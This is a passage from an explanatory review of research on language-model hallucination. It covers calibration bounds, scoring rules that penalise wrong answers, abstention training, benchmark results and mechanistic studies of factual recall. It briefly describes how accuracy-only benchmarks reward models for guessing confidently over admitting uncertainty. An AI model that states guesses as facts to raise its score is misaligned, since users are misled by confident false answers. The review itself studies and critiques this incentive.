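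Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in training and the model can't answer "I don't know". There are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them. It therefore misclassifies only the valid date, which makes its misclassification rate 1/2. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a model that picks dates at random is wrong.

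The same formula also covers models that have the information they need but use it badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Assuming the two models had similar training data, they conclude that V3 is a poor model for this task. A failure to recall a stored fact would fit in this category, so their general theory is compatible with the WikiProfile results. Only the narrower theorem about arbitrary facts attributes errors to missing knowledge.

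### What the proof assumes

For questions about arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues' bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. The third term matters more than it may seem to. With s at 20%, a million examples and no miscalibration, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%. With 100 million examples it is about 18%.

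The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. A more restrictive assumption is that each answer is random and independent of the others. This is reasonable for birthdays, but the bound doesn't apply to facts like nationality, which a model can often guess from someone's name.

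Kalai and Vempala's original version also assumes that the unseen facts have fairly similar probabilities. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, shows that without this assumption the error term grows with the size of the training set, and the bound becomes vacuous when the set is large enough.

The most important assumption is calibration, but Kalai and colleagues require only a weak form of it. Statements that the model gives a probability above 1/E should make up the same share of its output as of real text. A model can meet this requirement without having learned any facts, as the birthday example shows. Pretraining also pushes a model towards it, because if the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would improve the model's predictions.

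A model can avoid all errors by giving up calibration. One that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither does a database of checked answers that abstains on any question it doesn't contain, but both predict ordinary text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue, contrary to a common claim, that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained, and only if they predict text well.

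### How scoring rewards a guess

Developers train base models further before releasing them, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training works less well than it should because developers also want high benchmark scores. Most benchmarks measure plain accuracy, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one that knows the same facts but abstains when unsure.

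"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the coding test SWE-bench. Nine use right-or-wrong scoring and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

Their proposed fix is to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and set the penalty to match. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

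p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t, so a model gains by answering only when its confidence is above the stated threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 40% confidence, the expected score for answering is then 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, compared with +0.4 under ordinary scoring.

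| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 40% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.40 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

Some school exams penalise wrong answers this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the rule added to the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because they doubt that a few specialised hallucination tests can outweigh all the other benchmarks. Developers could also add a similar rule to their RL reward.

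The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what a score-maximising model would do. Kalai and colleagues do not train the same model under both scoring rules to measure how much hallucination the scoring causes. A model also needs to estimate its chance of being right accurately, and many do not. In *ConfRAG*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-70B to state its confidence when answering a set of factual questions called CRAG. When it gave a confidence of 80%, it was right only 33% of the time.

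### Training a model to say it is unsure

Telling a model to abstain when unsure does not reliably reduce its wrong answers. Huang and colleagues added the instruction "Answer only if you are confident" to questions drawn from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-70B still answered 26% of the questions wrong, and its right answers fell from 52% to 47%. On the CRAG benchmark, the instruction reduced wrong answers from 26% to 20%.

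They then trained the model to follow the instruction, using a method they call ConfQA. They asked it about 3,000 simple facts from DBpedia, split evenly among well-known, moderately known and obscure subjects. They trained it to give the gold label when its answer was right and to say it was unsure when its answer was wrong. The table compares the original model, without the instruction, with the trained model. For each model, the remaining answers are abstentions.

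| Questions | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | Wrong before (%) | Wrong after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 5.2 |
| IMDb (films) | 44.8 | 32.5 | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| SimpleQA | 20.0 | 4.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 |
| CRAG | 58.7 | 39.4 | 25.7 | 4.4 |

Huang and colleagues summarise this as a fall in hallucination from 20–40% to below 5%, which is accurate except on DBpedia, where the rate was 5.2%. Hallucination also fell on kinds of questions that were not in the training set. But on DBpedia the model lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided, and on SimpleQA it lost three quarters of its right answers.

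Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer loses one point, ConfQA hardly changes the DBpedia score, which goes from 26.0 to 26.3. If it loses three points, as it does at t = 0.75, the score rises from −26.0 to 15.9. Huang and colleagues designed the method for systems that search for an answer whenever the model is unsure, so withholding a right answer only slows the response. For a model without search, they suggest leaving out the instruction after training, which preserves most of the right answers but reduces hallucination only mildly.

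A stricter rule for what counts as known worsens the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones. In the same study, Huang and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains the model to abstain unless it answers correctly in at least four of five attempts. Wrong answers on DBpedia fell to 1.5%, but right answers fell to 17.0%. They attribute much of this loss to the consistency requirement. Weakly held facts fail that requirement, so the method teaches the model to withhold them even when it would have answered correctly.

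*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) treats weakly held facts more gently. Its method, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, samples five answers to each training question, and the share that are right becomes the question's knowledge score. The higher the score, the more the question counts in training:

weight = (5 × knowledge score + 1) / 6

A fact that the model gets right every time has a weight of 1. A fact that it never gets right has a weight of 1/6, and its training answer is the gold label followed by a special marker that means "I don't know". The method omits the marker if even one of the five answers is right, so it trains the model to answer a fact that it got right only once, but with a weight of only 1/3. The invented Lorn question, which the model gets right 9.4% of the time, would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one right answer in five and therefore no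 marker.

The paper tests this on Llama 3.2-3B, a much smaller model than the one Huang and colleagues used. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, the trained model added the marker to only 11% of its right answers, compared with 50% for an earlier method called R-Tuning. Of the answers the trained model marked, 92% were wrong. On medical exam questions, it marked 22% of its right answers, compared with 75% for R-Tuning.

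These figures leave out the wrong answers that the model fails to mark, which can be calculated from the published rates. After ordinary fine-tuning, which never uses the marker, the model answers 69% of HaluEval questions wrongly. After knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, it gives unmarked wrong answers to about 31%, while its unmarked right answers fall from 31% to about 26%. On the medical questions, unmarked wrong answers fall from 80% to about 40%, and unmarked right answers from 20% to about 15%. The model loses far fewer right answers per error avoided than with ConfQA, but it still makes many errors.

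Part of this difference comes from the models' starting points. Before training, the small model never abstained and was usually wrong, so it had many bad guesses to drop. Llama-3.1-70B already abstained on 22% of the DBpedia questions, and may have already dropped the guesses that were easiest to drop.

An ablation in the same paper separates the effect of the weighting from that of the marker. With the weighting alone, average accuracy across the three question sets was 39.2%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the marker lowered it to 37.0%, even though right answers with the marker still counted as right. Training a model to express doubt therefore seems to lower its accuracy slightly, beyond any loss from the answers it withholds.

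The paper acknowledges that a model may know a fact without producing it, but its training labels treat this the same as not knowing the fact. ConfQA does the same. This makes sense if most wrong answers reflect missing knowledge. If the recall view is right, both methods sometimes train a model to say it doesn't know a fact that it does know.

### Where frontier models stood in late 2026

The best current models make far fewer false statements than those of a year earlier, at least on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Models taking it have no search tools, are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and lose a point for each wrong answer. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct.

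In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8. Jackson and colleagues put its accuracy at 36%, so it must have answered about 31% of all questions incorrectly.

By the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In April 2026, on the older set of questions, the lowest rate was 17%, for Grok 4.20. Scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable, but the comparison probably understates the progress, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

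Models still differ greatly in how much they guess. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 means it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly. Under ordinary scoring, Fable 5.1 scores nine points higher. With a penalty of three points for each error, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

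The very lowest hallucination rate may also come with lower accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top three on net score, so its score was at most 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy was at most 48%, at least 20 points below Fable 5.1's.

Kalai and colleagues have also got part of what they wanted from the main leaderboards. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its overall index of model capability. Accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page defines as 1 minus the hallucination rate. If a model is right on half the questions and abstains on the rest, one more guess would raise the index on average only if its chance of being right were above about 50%. For a model that is right on a fifth of the questions, the break-even point is about 38%. The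 instructions to the model don't include these break-even points, though, and Kalai and colleagues think an explicit threshold is important.

These scores don't show what the developers changed. Net scores could have risen because the models store more facts, recall them better or abstain more appropriately. Better abstention can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose.

### Where the two explanations differ

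On both views, models lack many obscure facts and will usually be wrong when they guess about them. Both are also consistent with WikiProfile's finding that the strongest models store nearly all the facts it tests. Much of what is on Wikipedia also appears elsewhere on the web, and Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't require errors on facts that a model has seen several times. The two views differ on how many of the false answers people receive concern such repeated facts.

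The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a model tries again. If it never learned someone's birthday, its guesses should scatter over the calendar, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, and the right date should come up no more often than chance. Rewording the question or giving the model longer to think shouldn't help. If the model has stored the fact, the right answer should come up more often than chance, and a better prompt or more thinking should sometimes produce it.

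They also differ on what practice can do. On the recall view, training a model to answer some questions correctly could improve its answers to others without giving it any new facts. But practice on other people's birthdays can't supply a birthday the model never saw. Unless further training teaches the missing fact itself, it can only turn a wrong answer into an abstention.

Abstention training offers a third comparison. If wrong answers are mostly blind guesses, a model should be able to drop them without losing many right answers. If many concern weakly held facts, it should lose right answers too, because it sometimes gets those facts right. The small model in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* fits the first pattern better, and Llama-3.1-70B fits the second. This is roughly what the WikiProfile results would suggest, since small models have more facts they never encoded. But the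 two studies used different questions and methods, so the contrast is only weak evidence.

Kim and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence because it asked the same questions under different instructions. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" removed most of its confabulations but hardly changed the share of semantic illusions, which are errors on facts the model could get right if the question were reworded or asked again. Permission to abstain, at least, seems to reduce errors on unlearned facts much more than errors on weakly held ones.

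## Do hallucinations concentrate on weakly held facts?

The case for training on weakly held facts assumes that hallucinations concentrate on them. This could mean that models get weakly held facts wrong more often than firmly held ones, that weakly held facts account for most wrong answers, or that the weakness causes the wrong answers, so that strengthening a fact would remove them. One of these can be true when another is false. For example, if a model gets 40% of 100 weakly held facts wrong and 5% of 900 firmly held ones, its error rate is eight times higher on the weak facts, but 45 of its 85 errors are about the firm ones.

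The claim that models make more errors on weakly held facts is partly true by definition, because researchers usually call a fact weakly held when the model often gets it wrong. If a model always answers and is right about Edda Lorn's birthplace in 9.4% of samples, it must be wrong in the other 90.6%. Testing the claim requires a measure of strength that doesn't depend on the model's answers, usually how often the fact or its subject appears in text.

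### Rare facts and wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) matched names in pretraining text to the people, places and things they refer to, then counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer (Lorn and Ribe, for the Lorn question). Models answered questions better when there were more such documents. The team estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents. That now looks too pessimistic for Wikipedia facts, since the strongest models have stored nearly all of them, although WikiProfile still shows a large gap in recall between rare and popular facts.

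*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of questions generated from the Wikidata database, each with a popularity score. According to *CoLoTa* (2025), a later benchmark paper, this work found that models memorise obscure facts less well. Popularity is a rougher measure than a document count because it usually describes the subject, not the fact. For example, millions of people may read about a film star even though almost no documents mention the star's first school.

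Errors on rare facts could also have other causes, such as more ambiguous questions or less reliable gold labels. *CoLoTa* describes the relationship Kandpal and colleagues found as both causal and correlational, but most later evidence is correlational. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review this research and conclude that larger models do better on average but still fail on rare, specialised, cultural and time-sensitive facts.

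Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested 32 models on facts from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. Their 1,094 questions concern details on which sources disagree. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August, and a model must name both for full marks. The three best models earned full marks on about half the questions, and on fewer than 3% they named neither account or added a wrong one. Small models failed this way far more often. In the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate was 81% with 2 billion parameters and 8.5% with 397 billion.

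The team also counted how many of the low-quality pages supported each account. With support for the other account held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in support for the more common account was associated with a complete-failure rate 10 percentage points lower. The same increase for the less common account was associated with a 15-point higher share of answers that named both. So a model's recall of an account seems to depend on how well the training text supports both that account and its rival. Developers don't disclose their training data, so these counts are only a proxy for what each model was trained on.

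These facts are less obscure than the pages they came from. The team kept a question only if authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, supported both accounts, and Mother Teresa is well known. A model may also have stored a date but omit it because it treats the date as a mistake.

### Learning about some people and inventing others

Researchers can control exposure by writing the training text themselves. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, typically with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people. They adapted the design from Allen-Zhu and Li. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The test biographies used sentences that the model had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating memorised text.

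The models that Zucchet and colleagues trained first learned how common each answer was overall, such as the share of people born in Shanghai. They then made no progress for a long time, while they developed the internal circuits that recall depends on. They learned facts about individuals only after this plateau. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, but the rarest people limited how fast the models learned about the whole population. Because the researchers controlled how often each person appeared, this is causal evidence that exposure affects how well a model holds a fact, at least in small models.

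How well a model recalls a fact also depends on its exposure to other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that including a few "celebrities" with many biographies helps the model recall facts about people who have only one. Zucchet and colleagues suggest this is partly because frequently mentioned people help the model develop its recall circuits sooner, and it can then use those circuits for everyone.

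As soon as the models began learning about individuals, they became overconfident about people who weren't in the training data. Suppose there are 200 equally common birthplaces. A model with no information about a person should give each town a probability of 0.5%. If it instead gives one town 60% and divides the rest equally, the true town will usually get only 0.2%. The average prediction loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer) then rises from 5.3 to about 6.2. These numbers are invented, but Zucchet and colleagues likewise compared the model's loss on people outside the training data with that of an ideal model that has no information about individuals.

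The models had never learned facts about these strangers and had no option to abstain, so the experiment can't show whether errors peak on weakly held facts. It shows instead that a model can become overconfident as a side effect of learning, whereas Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns the errors that even a calibrated model must make. The models were still less confident about strangers than about people they had read about, so a confidence threshold would catch some of the errors.

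Further training on new people quickly damaged what the models knew about the original ones, and mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. Further training on people already in the pretraining data did not cause this damage, which is encouraging for attempts to reinforce known facts.

### How a familiar name can lead to a false answer

If a model can abstain, partial knowledge could be worse than none:

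false-answer rate = chance of answering × (1 − chance of being right when it answers)

The table applies this to three people, with invented numbers.

| Person | Chance of answering | Right when it answers | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to the model | 10% | 1% | 9.9% |
| Familiar name, few facts stored | 90% | 30% | 63% |
| Famous | 100% | 97% | 3% |

False answers peak on the half-familiar person because the model recognises the name and tries to answer instead of abstaining. If it always answered, the unknown person would have the highest rate of false answers, at 99%. Whether hallucinations concentrate on weakly held facts therefore depends partly on when a model abstains.

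Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found part of this mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known subjects, such as LeBron James, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as the fictional player Wilson Brown.

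The team then changed these features while the 2-billion-parameter chat model answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature made the model refuse nearly every question. In a separate example, the same change made the model refuse a question about a well-known player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The features therefore affect whether the model answers, although the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

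The evidence that familiarity itself produces false answers is weaker. Strengthening the known-subject feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The changes were also about twice the usual size of the hidden state, so an ordinary familiar name may have less effect.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use a similar mechanism. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar subjects suppress them. In one case, the model gave a false answer when asked for a paper by a researcher whose name it recognised, apparently because the name alone had suppressed the refusal.

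This plausibly explains how hallucinations could concentrate on weakly held facts, but Ferrando and colleagues discarded subjects that fell between known and unknown, so they didn't test the half-familiar cases where false answers should be most common.

### When knowledge and self-judgment separate

A model can abstain at the right times only if its judgment of what it knows matches what it can recall. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested whether further training preserves this match. They borrowed "feeling of knowing" from psychology, where it means a person's sense of whether they can answer, but they don't claim that models have feelings. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly and calculated

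score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They measured the quality of these judgments by AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The team fine-tuned seven models first on factual answers and then on judging whether they could answer. The table shows accuracy before and after the factual training, and AUROC before any fine-tuning and after each stage.

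| Model | Accuracy before → after | AUROC before | After factual training | After judgment training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
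| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Factual training raised accuracy in every model but worsened self-judgment in six of the seven. Qwen2.5-3B gained the most accuracy, and its self-judgment fell almost to chance. Some models more often judged that they couldn't answer questions they would have got right, while the larger Qwen models more often judged that they could answer questions they got wrong. Judgment training restored self-judgment and kept most of the accuracy gains.

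The harm was greater in another experiment, in which the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 68% to 87%, but on other TriviaQA questions accuracy fell from 67% to 55% and AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.52.

Fu and colleagues show that a model can learn a fact without becoming better at judging whether to state it. When they disrupted and restored hidden states, they found the self-judgment signal about two-thirds of the way through the network, later than the layers where earlier research had located factual associations. This fits the idea that storing a fact and judging whether to state it are at least partly separate. The team didn't sort questions by how firmly the model held the answer, so their results don't show whether errors concentrate on weakly held facts.

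### Missing facts and wrong choices inside the network

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for where recall fails inside the network. In their account, lower layers first retrieve many attributes of the subject, and attention in upper layers then selects the one that answers the question. They call an error an enrichment hallucination if the lower layers never retrieve the right answer, and an extraction hallucination if the lower layers retrieve it but the upper layers select something else.

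The team told these apart by converting each lower-level component's output into a ranking of possible next words. They counted the right answer as retrieved if it ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer.

| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors with the answer not retrieved | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors with the answer retrieved but not selected | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

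Enrichment hallucinations tended to involve obscure subjects, and the wrong answers were often nonsensical. In extraction hallucinations, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. The Lorn error might be an extraction hallucination, if the model retrieves both towns and then selects the better-known Aarhus.

The top-1% test is easy to pass, though. For Llama-2, an answer passes if it ranks among the first 320 words or word pieces in at least one of 32 layers. If the rankings were random and independent across layers, an arbitrary word would pass 27% of the time. The rankings aren't random, but common answers, such as the names of large countries, may rank highly for many subjects. Extraction hallucinations could therefore include facts that the model never stored.

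A model's accuracy is weak evidence of which step fails. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment hallucinations because it has less general knowledge than newer models, but Pythia is slightly less accurate than GPT-J and has the opposite mix of errors. These percentages from older models are therefore a poor guide to current ones.

### Confident errors on known facts

Models sometimes make errors about facts they hold firmly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, under both greedy decoding and random sampling. They then asked the same questions again, adding one of two introductions before each. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. The other describes students Alice and Bob taking a difficult test and includes deliberate spelling mistakes.

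The models now got some of the answers wrong. The team measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty above the threshold. In Mistral-7B, about a fifth of the errors after the child's introduction had a probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9, so instruction tuning seems to have increased the model's certainty in its wrong answers.

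The same questions tended to produce these errors under both introductions, so the errors weren't just noise. For Llama on TriviaQA, the two sets of high-certainty errors overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Later experiments in *HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, put the share of high-certainty errors at 9% to 43%.

The percentages are shares of the errors on known facts that the altered prompts produced, not of all hallucinations, and such errors were relatively rare compared with right answers in the 2025 *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* experiments. The Alice and Bob introduction may also encourage mistakes, because in it most students get at most three of the four questions right and Bob only needs to pass. A model that continues this text with a wrong answer might be predicting Bob's answer fairly well. The child's introduction doesn't have this problem,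 and it also produced high-certainty errors.

### Errors from misleading associations

A model may also have learned the facts it needs but answer from a stronger association. Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions to test this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In their example, the physicist did not formulate special relativity, so the answer is Enrico Fermi, but a model might still answer Albert Einstein because of his link with relativity. They also asked two separate questions, called probes, about the facts needed to decide.

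The table shows the results for each model at its higher reasoning setting.

| Model | Both probes right (% of questions) | Error rate, both right | Error rate, at least one wrong | Share of errors with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3 | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.3 | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.0 | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.7 | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80.4% |

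Every model made errors far more often when it had failed a probe. Without reasoning, though, knowing the facts hardly helped DeepSeek, which made errors on 34% of questions when it passed both probes and 41% when it didn't. Most of GPT-5.2's errors came from questions on which it could state the relevant facts. It made 159 errors on the roughly 2,546 questions where it passed both probes and 141 on the other 379, even though its error rate was six times lower on the first group. Across all settings, the model had failed both probes in at most 5.5% of errors.

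A model can pass a probe for a fact it holds only weakly. If it recalls each of two facts 70% of the time, independently, it will pass both probes 49% of the time and may still fail to recall them when answering the main question. So some of the errors that Hu and colleagues attribute to misleading associations could involve weakly held facts.

Hu and colleagues' mathematical account also assumes much of its conclusion. They treat the model's choice between two candidate answers as depending on how common each association was in pretraining, and assume that the prompt doesn't change the candidates' relative probability. Under these assumptions, the wrong answer must win if its association was much more common. They present this as a simplified case and say that stronger evidence in the prompt can reverse the outcome.

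Fame alone didn't explain the errors. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of questions, as measured by Wikipedia page views, page length and links, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific associations, such as a scientist's link to an award or institution, are responsible, but they did not measure these associations in the training data.

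*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. The paper counts logical inconsistencies and claims without clinical support as hallucinations, so many of these errors would fall outside a study of factual recall. It may also be hard to tell the two kinds of error apart from an answer alone, because a model that misremembers how quickly a drug acts could appear to be reasoning badly about timing. Still, where a task requires much reasoning, weakly held facts may account for only a minority of errors.

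### How many errors involve weakly held facts

The SliCK categories allow a rough estimate for one older model, PaLM 2. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, its greedy answers were always wrong for WeaklyKnown facts (17% of the total) and Unknown facts (36%). For MaybeKnown facts (23%), they were wrong on one to nine of the ten prompts. If the model never abstained, weakly held facts (WeaklyKnown and MaybeKnown) account for between 35% and 51% of its wrong greedy answers, and Unknown facts account for the rest.

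The share is higher in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where semantic illusions made up 63% of errors (excluding expressed uncertainty) when the prompts asked only for an answer, and 94% when they also invited "I don't know". The increase fits the familiar-name explanation, but semantic illusions also include lucky guesses and facts the model knows well but missed in one wording.

Weakly held facts probably account for most false answers when a strong model answers simple questions about well-documented subjects. Missing knowledge is likely to matter more for small models or for facts that rarely appear in text. Questions about scientists, such as those Hu and colleagues used, are harder to classify because the models could usually state each fact when asked about it separately.

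### Whether weakness is the cause

To show that holding facts weakly causes errors, an experiment would have to change how firmly a model holds a fact and nothing else. Zucchet and colleagues come closest, because they controlled how often each invented person appeared. Most experiments on larger models change something else. For example, when Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate fell from 37.2% to 3.4%, but the models no longer had to recall the facts.

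*HACK* used steering, which changes a model's hidden states as it answers. Steering reduced errors by up to 22% on facts that the model could state reliably when asked directly, but by less than 8% on facts that it consistently got wrong. Better access to stored facts can therefore prevent some errors without adding new knowledge. But the experiment left out facts that a model gets right only occasionally.

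Weak encoding is also unlikely to be the only cause, since changes to a model's refusal features or self-judgment can affect whether it gives a false answer without making any fact easier to recall. Rival answers matter too. In the Lorn example, strengthening "Ribe" enough would correct the model's most common answer, "Aarhus". Suppressing "Aarhus" would also make "Ribe" the most common answer, but the model would still be right only a small fraction of the time. Training the model to abstain would prevent the false answer, but the user still wouldn't learn where Lorn was born.

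## Does rewarding correct answers make weakly held facts reliable?

When a model gives the right answer, "Ribe", in 9.4% of its samples, reinforcement learning can reward those samples. Yang and colleagues found that such rewards make right answers much more frequent, even for facts that the training questions didn't cover, but some of the gain they measured comes from answers that are easier to grade. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two of the models Yang's team used under tighter constraints and found almost no gain on such facts.

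### Training on some facts and testing on others

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on closed-book questions, which a model must answer without search or documents. They prompted the models to give a single name or phrase and no reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if the response was correct and 0 otherwise.

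The experiments used four sets of questions: TriviaQA, PopQA, the deliberately difficult SimpleQA, and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. The models trained on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA or Natural Questions, 5,000 from PopQA, or 2,000 from SimpleQA. Training made eight passes through each set, with five rollouts per question in each pass.

To rule out memorisation, the team looked for test questions that resembled training questions and used the 72B model to judge whether each pair asked for the same fact. They dropped the test questions that did, including 310 of the 3,610 from Natural Questions.

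The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly, averaged over the three models.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| DPO (preference pairs) | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

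The largest gain was Llama's on Natural Questions, from 30.2% to 46.4%. Larger models also improved, with Qwen2.5-72B rising from 34.6% to 49.6%. The 7B version of Qwen reached 34.1% after training, almost matching the 72B version before training. Training on one of the three easier datasets also improved accuracy on the other two.

None of the training did much to improve accuracy on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to sparse rewards, since the models started at about 4% accuracy and rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce. But models trained on the other datasets received plenty of rewards and still made little progress on SimpleQA. The models had probably never stored most of the facts needed to answer its questions.

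### Why penalties for wrong answers may matter

Each alternative in the table lacks something that RL has. Supervised fine-tuning uses neither the model's own answers nor its mistakes. It quickly raised accuracy on the training questions but barely changed accuracy on new ones, except on PopQA.

Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on its own correct answers and never penalises wrong ones. The team sampled five answers per question, fine-tuned the model on one of the correct ones, and repeated this for up to 15 rounds. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose at first and then collapsed.

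Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Here the preferred answer was the gold label, and the rejected one was the model's most common wrong answer in 16 samples. DPO therefore uses wrong answers, but the pairs stay fixed as the model changes.

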